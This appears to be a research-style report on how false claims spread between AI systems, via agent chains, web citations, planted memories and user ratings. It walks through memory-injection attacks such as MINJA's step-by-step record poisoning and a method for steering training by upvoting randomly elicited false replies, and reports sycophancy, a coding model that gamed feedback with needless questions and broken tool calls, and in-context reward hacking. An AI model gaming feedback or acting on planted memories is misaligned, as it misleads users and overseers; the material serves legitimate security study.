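Suppose three agents score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, where lower is better. The second agent raises the score by 25% (ρ₂ = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25), and the third lowers it by 40% (ρ₃ = −0.20 / 0.50 = −0.40). The amplification factor, A, is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. A value below 1 means the last answer scored better than the first, so A alone would not show that the second agent made the answer worse.

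The average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 (A = 0.84) in the real chains of two and from 0.422 to 0.272 (A = 0.64) in the chains of three. Jamshidi and colleagues also matched each claim to the closest claim in the next agent's answer and sorted the results.

| What happened to the claim at the next agent | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed a hallucination | 21.3% |
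| It moved closer to the facts | 19.4% |
| The agent left it out | 11.4% |
| It became a worse hallucination | 7.3% |
| It was true, and the agent distorted or needlessly removed it | 3.8% |
| It changed into a different claim | 1.6% |

Errors grew in about one case in 14 and stayed level in about one in five. They grew less often at the second handover (5.6%) than at the first (8.9%).

### Why the scores fell

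The improvement came at a price. In the chains of three, factual accuracy, which Jamshidi and colleagues measured separately, slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Later agents apparently removed some true details along with the false ones. A single model that could look up documents had a worse hallucination score than the three-agent chain but the best accuracy, at 0.815. (Its hallucination score is 0.352 in one comparison and 0.333 in another, which is a reason not to lean on small differences.)

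It's also unclear how much of the fall in scores came from passing answers along. Each model's average score exactly matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. If LLaMA writes more cautious answers, the last score would be lowest even without the earlier answers.

In a separate test of all six possible model orders, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with LLaMA last and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last, so the choice of final model matters a lot. GPT-5.3 had averaged about 0.42 when it went first. It seems to have done better when it had other models' answers to work from, which suggests that the chain itself had some benefit. But Jamshidi and colleagues report that later rewriting increased hallucination when LLaMA went first and DeepSeek-V3 last, although they give only the final score of 0.304 for that order.

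The scoring method adds more uncertainty. Scoring answers without first splitting them into claims raised the three-agent result from 0.272 to 0.338. The paper describes that splitting step as part of the scoring only, not of writing the answers. A change in how hallucination was measured therefore moved the score by 0.066, nearly as much as the average agent did (0.072).

The topics probably made correction easier too. All three models were trained on text about photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, so a later agent could recognise an earlier agent's mistake without looking anything up. The school's boiler contract is not in any model's training data, so if one agent reports a five-year warranty, the next has no basis for correcting it without the contract or the warranty document. The study design includes chains of five and seven agents and runs with planted errors, which would test more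 directly whether errors persist, but the results cover neither.

### The paper that Claude Shannon never wrote

On the web, another company's system may read a false answer with no record of where it came from. *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* (Sims, 2023) describes an early case involving Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory.

Daniel Griffin, an information science researcher, was collecting examples of chatbots giving false information. He posted two false chatbot answers about Shannon on his blog, with a disclaimer that they were untrue, but search engines indexed them anyway. Griffin later found that Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard responded to specific questions about Shannon by crediting him with a paper he never wrote. Neither answer identified its source as chatbot output. Griffin reported the problem on X in September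 2023, and Microsoft then corrected Bing.

At one point in this chain, the false claim was part of a true statement that chatbots had said something wrong. Bing and Bard repeated the claim without the warning. Wu's assistant failed in a similar way when it turned accurate error messages into news. The exact route is a little uncertain, because Sims describes the bots as drawing on the blog's warning, while Griffin, in a message on X, blames his links to the chat results. If Bing drew on the linked chats directly, its source text may not have included the disclaimer.

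Microsoft suggested that the problem is more likely on subjects that people have written little about. That makes sense for a nonexistent paper, because nobody writes a page saying that Shannon did not write it until someone claims that he did. As a result, no page contradicted the false answer.

### A Google update that never happened

In a more recent case, Lily Ray, a search rankings consultant, asked the AI search engine Perplexity for news about her field. Its answer described a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" from Google. Ray writes in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026) that she doubted this immediately, partly because Google hadn't named its core updates in years. Perplexity cited two posts on marketing agencies' blogs, both of which she judged to be AI-generated.

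She thinks a model invented the update in one article, and automated sites then copied it and cited one another. This fits what she saw, but nobody has identified the first article or shown that a model wrote it. A person could have misunderstood something, since Google already had a search feature called "Perspectives". The later part of the loop is better documented. Months afterwards, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers still described how the update had changed rankings. On further questioning, a model appeared to identify the update as nonexistent, so its first answer may have depended more on the search results than on what it had learned in training.

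Microsoft could correct Bing's answer about Shannon within its own product, but the fake update was on many sites with different owners, so deleting one page would have left the others up.

### Falsehoods that people made up

In other well-known cases, a person invented the claim. When a chatbot repeats a planted lie, it shows that false text on the web can get into answers, but not how often models put false text there.

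Ray ran such a test herself in January 2026, when she published an article about another Google update that had never happened. She made up the update and a model wrote the article, which said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". According to Search Engine Journal, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeated the story within 24 hours, although hers was the only site to report it. They also built a new false claim on the planted one by linking the pizza to a real episode in 2024, when Google's AI had trouble with questions about pizza. ChatGPT repeated the story too, but warned that it didn't match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to spread it.

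Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called "bixonimania" and uploaded two fake studies about it in early 2024, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Mind Matters' *AI chatbots fronted a fake eye disease and told everyone about it*. Chatbots later told people with sore, itchy eyes that they might have it, as Feltman explains in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*. Three researchers in India then cited the fake studies as genuine in a medical journal, which retracted their paper once the hoax came out, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*.

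Until the retraction, a search could find the disease in a peer-reviewed paper, which looks like much better evidence than an unreviewed upload. The citation doesn't prove that an AI system was involved in that step, because people also cite papers they haven't read carefully.

### How many cited pages a model wrote

The most systematic evidence on AI-written sources comes from *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The researchers asked the four systems 712 questions about politics, health and the environment that people had asked other AI systems. The four systems cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged about 16% of those.

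| System | Cited sources flagged as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

These figures are probably too low for the pages that Pangram checked. In preliminary tests, it wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-generated material. Allaham and Diakopoulos chose Pangram over a similar detector because they wanted a cautious estimate.

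The flagged pages came mostly from obscure sites. The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. This fits Microsoft's suggestion about thinly covered subjects, since a system that finds nothing on a major site has to rely on minor ones.

An AI-generated page can be accurate, as when a company uses a model to tidy up a correct article. The audit didn't check the accuracy of the pages it flagged. The 16% therefore measures how often another model's error could enter an answer, and the share of answers that repeat such an error must be lower. The audit also can't show whether these systems prefer AI-generated text or simply find a lot of it. To separate the two, researchers would have to run the same questions on collections of pages that differ only in how much of the text a model wrote.

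### When a search seems to confirm a guess

A search can make a hallucination look well supported even if nobody has published it. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that plan their own searches, describes the loop that makes this possible. The model writes each search query from everything in its working memory, including its own earlier conclusions. A false conclusion can therefore shape the query and, through it, the documents that come back. The search tool ranks documents by how well they match the query's words or meaning and doesn't check whether the query is based on a mistake.

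The school's assistant might guess that the boiler warranty lasts five years, then check by searching for "five-year boiler warranty". It would find plenty of pages about five-year warranties, which may all be accurate but concern other boilers. A search for the make and model with the word "warranty" would be more likely to find the document showing that the warranty lasts two years.

The difference is how likely a match would be if the guess were wrong. The figures in the table are made up, with the guess starting at a 50% chance of being right.

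| Search | Chance of a match if the guess is right | Chance of a match if it is wrong | Chance that the guess is right, after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make, model and "warranty" | 60% | 2% | 97% |
| "Five-year boiler warranty" | 95% | 90% | 51% |

The second search nearly always finds a match, so that match provides almost no evidence. An assistant that gives both matches equal weight will be far too confident after the second.

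An older example shows how the wording of a question can carry through to the answer. In *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, Memon and West (2024) made up "Jevin's theory of social echoes" and asked two AI search engines, Perplexity and Arc Search, about it. Both explained the theory confidently and gave citations, but almost nothing in the answers was true. A traditional search engine could have returned no match.

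In another of their tests, Google's experimental AI search received the mistyped query "problems with abort". It found a news article saying that some women with a pregnancy complication had more infections if they waited than if they ended the pregnancy. The answer presented the article's figures as risks of abortion, which reversed the comparison. The source was genuine and the numbers were correct, so a reader who checked only that the figures appeared in the article would have missed the error.

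Citations often support an answer less than they seem to, even when the answer is right. In a *New York Times* analysis cited by Search Engine Journal, 56% of the correct answers from Google's AI Overviews linked to sources that didn't fully support them, up from 37% with an earlier model. An agent that accepts an answer because it has links may therefore be relying on pages that don't contain the claim.

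This evidence doesn't show how often a model's own guess leads it to misleading confirmation. Mishra and colleagues list compounding hallucinations as a risk of these systems, and the examples from Memon and West are single searches from 2023 and early 2024 in which people typed the queries. To measure the effect, researchers could give an agent the same task with and without a false conclusion in its memory, then compare the queries it writes, the documents it finds and how confident it becomes.

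Some systems already search more carefully. When Ray asked ChatGPT's paid GPT-5.4 model about a real Google update in March 2026, the model added the names of two known experts to its queries and limited some searches to their pages. This would probably have kept out the agency blogs behind the "Perspective" story. It might not help in the boiler case, because an agent can also put a wrong guess into a search of reliable sites.

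## False memories planted on purpose

A false claim on a web page can affect an answer only when a search retrieves the page. If an assistant saves the claim to its memory, the claim can influence conversations on other topics long after the user has closed the page, even if no search retrieves it again.

In memory poisoning, a person usually makes up the claim, so it doesn't begin as a hallucination. But the assistant often writes the memory entry in its own words.

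### How outside text becomes a memory

An attacker can plant a false memory without access to the memory store if the system saves the attacker's claim and later brings it back into the context.

Attackers can plant false memories because a model can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from others in its context. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model should treat only as information. If the assistant has a memory feature, these can include an instruction to save a false memory.

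Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways agents write to memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to save something. It may follow a developer's general rule to save whatever seems useful, so it can save a plausible claim that came with no instruction. The software may have a model summarise a session when it ends or gets too long, and the summary may include the claim. The agent may also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, including any harmful step the task contained.

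They tested these routes on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the agent saved the planted material, and the percentage of those in which that material affected a later session.

| What the attacker planted | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later effect, if saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: later effect, if saved |
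|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to remember | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| A plausible false fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| A claim repeated to get it into a session summary | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
| An invented record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 |

HERMES saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw. It also loads its saved memory into the context at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent decides to search. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) likewise distinguishes planted text that returns only when a search finds it from saved memory that enters every later conversation. In both cases, the planted claim remains after the session ends because it is kept in the memory store.

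These rates may not carry over to everyday use. The later question always concerned a subject related to the planted entry, so the entry had a good chance of being relevant. In some tests, the agent didn't have to fetch the planted text, which was already in its context and labelled as untrusted outside data. The label makes the high saving rates more worrying, because the agents often saved the text despite a warning that an ordinary web page would not include.

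Other agents are better at resisting attempts to change their memory. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. According to *Bad Memory in Agents*, a summary of that work, outside text could not easily make the agents overwrite their memory. But instructions already in their memory files reliably affected both current and later sessions.

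### Companies that planted recommendations

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Each button links to the user's assistant with a request already written. The user expects a summary, but the request also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The most aggressive examples added whole passages of advertising copy.

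The link fills in the assistant's message box, so the request arrives as if the user had typed it. A provenance label naming the user as the source would therefore be misleading.

Microsoft's security researchers found the practice by reviewing 60 days of email traffic for links to AI assistants. They identified at least 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, which their makers promote as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

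Microsoft counted attempts, but doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the claims or whether any recommendation changed. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of a saved claim uses a fictional website, which appears in an assistant's memories as a trusted source. The harms it describes, such as a finance chief choosing a cloud supplier on biased advice, are also invented.

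The true number of attempts could be much higher, because the review covered links in emails and would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites. Microsoft advises security teams to search for links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted source". That search would find prompts like these 50, but not a plausible false fact that an assistant saves without being told to.

Some attacks also work without a click. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) examines how social media posts can corrupt a personal agent's memory when the agent reads them during a routine task.

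### An attack through ordinary questions

The links that Microsoft found target the assistant of whoever clicks them. MINJA, short for "memory injection attack", lets one user affect the answers another user gets. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has an ordinary account and can ask questions and read the answers, but can't edit the memory or change other users' questions. The attack mainly requires that all users share one memory store, from which the agent retrieves past questions and answers as examples.

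Suppose the attacker wants a medical agent to look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should use B's records. The agent repeats the explanation in its reasoning and looks up B, and the system stores the exchange.

The attacker then asks similar questions, leaving out more of the explanation each time. The agent retrieves its earlier answers and imitates them, so it starts to supply the missing explanation itself. Eventually the store contains ordinary-looking questions about A, paired with reasoning that leads to B. When a clinician asks about A, the agent can retrieve one of these pairs as an example to follow.

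Dong and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. "Saved" is the percentage of the attacker's questions that produced the planted reasoning, and "later effect" is the same percentage for the victim's questions.

| Task | Model | Saved | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records, swapping patients | GPT-4 | 95.6 | 57.0 |
| Medical records, swapping medications | GPT-4 | 98.5 | 90.0 |
| Online shopping, swapping products | GPT-4 | 96.3 | 77.4 |
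| Online shopping, swapping products | GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Exam questions, changing answers | GPT-4 | 100.0 | 68.9 |
| Exam questions, changing answers | GPT-4o | 100.0 | 68.9 |

On average, the attack saved the reasoning 98.2% of the time and affected 76.8% of the victim's questions. The shopping agent was supposed to store only runs that its user judged successful, which offers little protection when that user is the attacker.

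### The same attacks on a fuller memory

These memories contained little that the agents could retrieve in place of the planted records. The medical agent started with four genuine records and the others with none. Ordinary users then asked 30 to 50 questions, none of them about the patient, medication, product or term under attack. A hospital system in regular use would probably hold genuine questions about patient A, which the agent might retrieve instead.

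Dong and colleagues varied the number of genuine questions from 25 to 100. In the patient-swapping task, the later effect fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It stayed above 80% for medications and hardly changed for shopping. They suggest the system had more trouble picking out the planted records in the patient task because the questions were short and similar to one another.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a much steeper drop in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They repeated the patient attack with two small models, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine entries, two of which concerned the targeted patient.

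| Model | Later effect, empty memory | Later effect, six genuine entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% |

With genuine entries present, the attack failed differently on the two models. GPT-4o-mini produced the planted reasoning for only about a quarter of the attacker's questions. Llama still accepted nearly all of it but answered the victim's question correctly. When the attacker asked four questions instead of two and the system retrieved ten entries instead of three, the rate at which the attack affected later answers rose to 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% for Llama. Retrieving more entries gave the planted ones a better chance of entering the context.

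Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records, but their evidence is thin. They tested one pair of patients, and their attacker asked two to four questions, compared with 15 for each medical or shopping target in the original study. Their system also matched questions by spelling rather than by meaning, which favoured genuine entries containing the right patient number. Millions of records about other people might not protect a patient who has only one or two entries.

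*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test. The attacker has no account and can only add text to one result that a tool returns to the agent, such as a document or message. The agent then does a series of ordinary tasks with no further interference. The planted text is meant to make the agent send a particular email or direct message, transfer $10, or recommend a certain hotel. The last goal is much like those of the companies that Microsoft identified.

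They ran GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, with five memory systems. Some runs began with an empty memory, and others with about 50 genuine conversations already stored. The table gives the percentage of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, then the percentage of runs in which this happened at least once.

| Memory system | Tasks affected, empty start | Tasks affected, 50 conversations | Runs affected, empty start | Runs affected, 50 conversations |
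|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2 | 4.7 | 46.8 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 2.7 | 1.5 | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 14.3 | 0.0 | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 32.3 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 8.4 | 5.3 | 60.5 | 45.2 |

The genuine conversations weakened every attack but stopped it completely only in Letta. With Memora, the agent followed the planted text in only one task in 19, but because runs averaged about 22 tasks, it did so at least once in nearly half of them.

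The systems saved the planted text about as often as before, but retrieval changed more. In Letta, the share of later tasks that retrieved the text fell from 55.7% to 7.9%. Letta keeps a small core memory that it supplies in every session. When it started with no memories, the planted text often stayed in use for dozens of sessions. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories affected what Letta put in the core, which would explain both the long persistence and the sharp drop in retrieval.

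Under more realistic conditions, systems therefore still save planted memories at high rates in most cases, but those memories affect later behavior less often. Whether a planted memory has an effect depends on whether the system retrieves genuine entries instead.

### When planting becomes a loop

A planted entry starts a loop through error reproduction, when the assistant acts on the entry and saves the result as a new one. The school's assistant is an example. The events in the table are invented, but the amount of evidence behind each one varies.

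| Event | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A heating firm's link tells the assistant to remember the firm as a trusted source | Microsoft found real links of this kind |
| The assistant saves the claim | Demonstrated in experiments, but not counted for the real links |
| Weeks later, the assistant recommends the firm for a boiler repair | Similar effects demonstrated in experiments, but not for the real links |
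| A session summary records the firm as the school's preferred contractor | Experiments have found planted content in new entries |
| Someone deletes the first entry, but the summary leads to another recommendation | Inferred |

By the fourth event, the claim is no longer connected to the link and looks like the school's own decision. Like the entries derived from the lamp rule, the new entry would remain if the original were deleted. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) uses the term "laundering" for the way memory software can turn hearsay into confidently stated fact.

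Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for the fourth event. They compared the memory before and after the attack to identify the original planted entries, then looked for the same content in entries that the system wrote or changed later. Of the tasks that retrieved planted content, 18% to 40% retrieved at least some of it from these later entries, depending on the memory system. The range rose to 37% to 63% after a model refined the planted text to suit each system.

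The researchers left retrieved memories out of each session's record, so the copies didn't come from saving the retrieved text again. Planted content could still return to memory through the agent's messages and actions, or when the memory software revised an older note. The figures combine these routes, so they don't show how often the agent saved the claim as its own conclusion. A product that saves the whole context, including retrieved entries, might make more copies.

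It's also unclear how much the copies strengthen an attack. The refined text produced more copies and made the agent more likely to act on what it retrieved, but better wording could explain both. To separate the effect of the copies from that of the wording, researchers would need to delete the original entry and compare runs with and without the copies.

MINJA demonstrates a fuller loop, because stored answers lead the agent to write more answers with the same false reasoning. The attacker keeps the loop going by asking more questions. In the medical system, which stores every exchange, the clinician's misdirected question could also become an example. This last step is an inference, because the reported rates cover the victim's answers, not their effect on later answers.

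Session summaries can carry planted text forward without the attacker's help. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated persistent memory poisoning in an agent built on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI applications. According to Automation Switch, the October 2025 demonstration used Amazon's default templates for session summaries, with the platform's optional guardrails switched off, and the agent ended up secretly sending out data. The demonstration shows that a planted entry can change later behaviour, but it does not show that successive summaries keep renewing the entry.

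An attacker can also try to make a planted entry renew itself. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes planted instructions that tell an agent to keep bringing them back into the context, so that they survive even when the system discards old material.

Agents that revise their own procedures might strengthen a planted step without being told to. Dash and colleagues argue that if a procedure runs without an error, the agent will treat every step as proven, including the harmful one, and may build later steps around it. They tested whether an agent saved a procedure and whether the saved procedure affected one later session. They did not follow it through repeated revisions, so this amplification remains a prediction.

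## User ratings that reinforce false or flattering answers

User ratings can spread a false answer further than a planted memory can, because training on ratings changes the model's replies to all users. Most raters mean no harm, but they often can't tell whether a reply is true. The school's office manager might give the letter about the boiler pump a thumbs-up on the day the assistant writes it, because it is clear and promises a free repair. The installer refuses two weeks later, but nobody changes the rating.

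### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

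OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

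Adding a new signal can change which reply wins even if the old signals stay the same, because each old signal then counts for less. The scores in this table are made up.

| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User ratings | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if ratings count for 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |

At 30%, training still favours the frank reply, but at 50% it favours the flattering one. OpenAI gives a similar explanation but does not publish its weightings. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

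The ratings were one of several changes in the update, which also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. OpenAI thinks these changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler reason, that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, so OpenAI's claim that they were partly to blame rests on judgement.

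The accounts don't count false statements either. Flattering answers and false answers are different problems, but they overlap when a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. It is reasonable to infer that the update produced more false statements of this kind, but OpenAI published no figure for them.

### Why the tests passed

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover skills such as maths and coding as well as chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy.

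OpenAI also ran an A/B test of the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the test whether the ratings were a good thing to train on.

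Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talk to each new model before release, and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

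*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation republished by Khaleej Times, describes a clearer warning. Employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, unless the discussion took place outside the formal testing. Employees also said that users of the new version were more likely to return each day, another measure that flattery can raise.

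OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Restoring an old version removes everything the new training did, good or bad, and the old version may have its own faults. The Decoder notes that the March version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

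OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. It also said it would let concerns about behaviour, including hallucination, block a release even when user metrics were good.

### Other habits that ratings reward

Ratings can also accidentally reinforce things other than flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how the developers of a commercial chat system trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. The predictions seemed sound at first because they ranked versions of the chat model much as the developers' main quality measure did. But the developers' attempt to train the chat model directly on such predictions failed.

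The ratings had several biases. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the prediction models learned to favour flattery. The share of positive ratings also differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score a reply based on the activity rather than the quality of the reply. The models also relied too much on whether the user had seemed satisfied earlier in the conversation.

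Another of these biases could directly encourage hallucination. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated but rated the concrete answer that came later. The prediction models therefore favored long answers over clarifying questions. In the school's case, an assistant that asks to see the warranty document may get no rating, while one that guesses "five years" may get a thumbs-up.

The developers still use the ratings, but they now use the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This gives the biases less influence than direct training did.

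Feedback can also push a model towards asking too many questions. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, turns its users' reactions into reward signals and produces a new version of its coding model every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, the model learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, and to make broken tool calls to avoid negative scores. The same training also made edits survive 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. With a five-hour cycle, a bad habit can reach users on the day it develops, but the developers can also correct it quickly.

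### The same drift without retraining

Feedback can change a model's behaviour even when nobody trains on it. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) showed this with social media posts in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. They gave a model its own past posts, along with the engagement each had received, and had it write new ones. These were more engaging but also more toxic.

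The term in their title refers to a model using feedback in its context to raise a score, with harmful side effects. This resembles the imitation that Xiong and colleagues found in agents with stored examples, but here the context also included a measure of success, so the model could move further in whatever direction had raised the score. Since the weights don't change, an operator can stop the effect by removing the old posts and scores from the context, though an operator who watches only engagement would have no reason to.

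### Getting a model to produce something worth upvoting

People can also give misleading ratings on purpose. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors in AI models, notes that this requires no access to a company's internal systems. An attacker could prompt a model to give undesirable replies, such as subtly biased ones, and rate them highly, gradually shifting the model's behaviour. The report describes this as a possibility but does not test it experimentally.

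*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the attack in which an ordinary user can write prompts and rate replies, but can't edit the replies or add anything else to the training data. This looks like a strong limit, because the user can reinforce only what the model has already produced.

An attacker who uses upvotes to teach a model a false claim needs a prompt that makes the false reply possible but not certain. Suppose the attacker wants the model to describe a "wag" as an animal from the African jungle, although no such animal exists. If the attacker asks what a wag is, the model will hardly ever give that answer, so the attacker will rarely have anything to upvote. If the attacker tells the model to repeat the claim, it will nearly always do so, but upvoting a reply that was already almost certain teaches the model little.

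A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model can give only two replies, and the false one has probability p. The attacker gets a chance to upvote it in a share p of attempts. When that happens, the push that training gives towards the false reply is proportional to 1 − p, the probability it still has left to gain. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p)

This is about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%, and 0.25 when p is 50%, so an attempt at even odds is worth about 25 attempts at either extreme.

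Hillel and colleagues ask the model to choose at random between a false statement and a harmless one, so the false statement comes up close to half the time. The attacker upvotes it when it does. In a stronger version of the attack, the prompt also contains an ordinary question about the subject, so that training links the false statement to that question.

To check that this works, they measured how often models gave the false statement. The rates on their workshop poster were 43% for GPT-5, about 47% for Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% for Zephyr-7B. A reply counted if it contained the false content, even mixed with correct information. The researchers used GPT-5 only in this step and did not retrain it.

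### From a chance reply to a lasting tendency

The main experiments used a preference-tuning method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because it takes one rated reply at a time. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training started:

r = ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so r is 0. If the reply becomes more likely, r rises. Training then tries to reduce this quantity for each rated reply:

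1 − σ( fβ(r − z) )

The value f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and larger inputs give larger outputs. The term z measures how far the model's replies to that prompt have moved overall, and the setting β, which was 0.1 here, helps keep the model close to the frozen copy. Training makes the reply more likely when f is +1, because a higher r then makes the whole quantity smaller, and less likely when f is −1, regardless of whether the reply is true.

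The model originally gave the false statement because of a random choice, but the rating doesn't record this. The training program receives an ordinary thumbs-up on a statement about wags and adjusts the weights to make that statement more likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the change can carry over to questions about wags that involve no random choice, including questions from other users.

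Hillel and colleagues tested this step with simulated logs. For each of the attacker's prompts, they included false replies with positive ratings and harmless replies with negative ones, mixed with ordinary examples from a public collection of rated replies. They therefore tested getting the model to give the false reply separately from training on the ratings, and did not follow a real user through both parts of the attack.

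### Choosing a false claim

In the first tests, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned. After training, the model answered questions with two options, one false and one harmless. The table shows how often Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, chose the false claim about a fictional animal.

| Training | Chose the false claim |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 200 poisoned examples using only the random choice | 51% |
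| 200 poisoned examples that also contained an ordinary question | 65% |
| 200 false answers added directly to the training data | 97% |

The last row is for comparison, because an ordinary user can't write training data. In the other rows, a number of ratings that one person could give had a large effect. A model with no preference would choose the false option half the time, so at 51%, the ratings had only removed the model's strong preference for the harmless option without creating one for the false option. Adding the ordinary question produced a moderate preference for the false claim.

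General ability barely changed. With the false answers added directly, the score on TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across many subjects, fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. A developer who checked the new model only with tests like this one would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Stating it unprompted

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the invented facts. The poster gives lower figures for large amounts of training data, 11% for the fictional animals and 8% for false financial news.

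GPT-4o judged these answers. It scored each one for stating the false claim and for subtler signs of influence, and the final score weighted these at 70% and 30%. An answer counted as poisoned at 0.4 or above, so subtle influence alone, which could add at most 0.3, was never enough. Human reviewers agreed with all of GPT-4o's classifications in a sample, but only after the researchers had used earlier disagreements to improve its instructions.

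The model could learn to state the claim, since 93% of its open-ended answers repeated the falsehood when Hillel and colleagues put false answers directly into the training data. The attacker's difficulty is getting the model to repeat a claim it learned from an artificial prompt when it answers an ordinary question.

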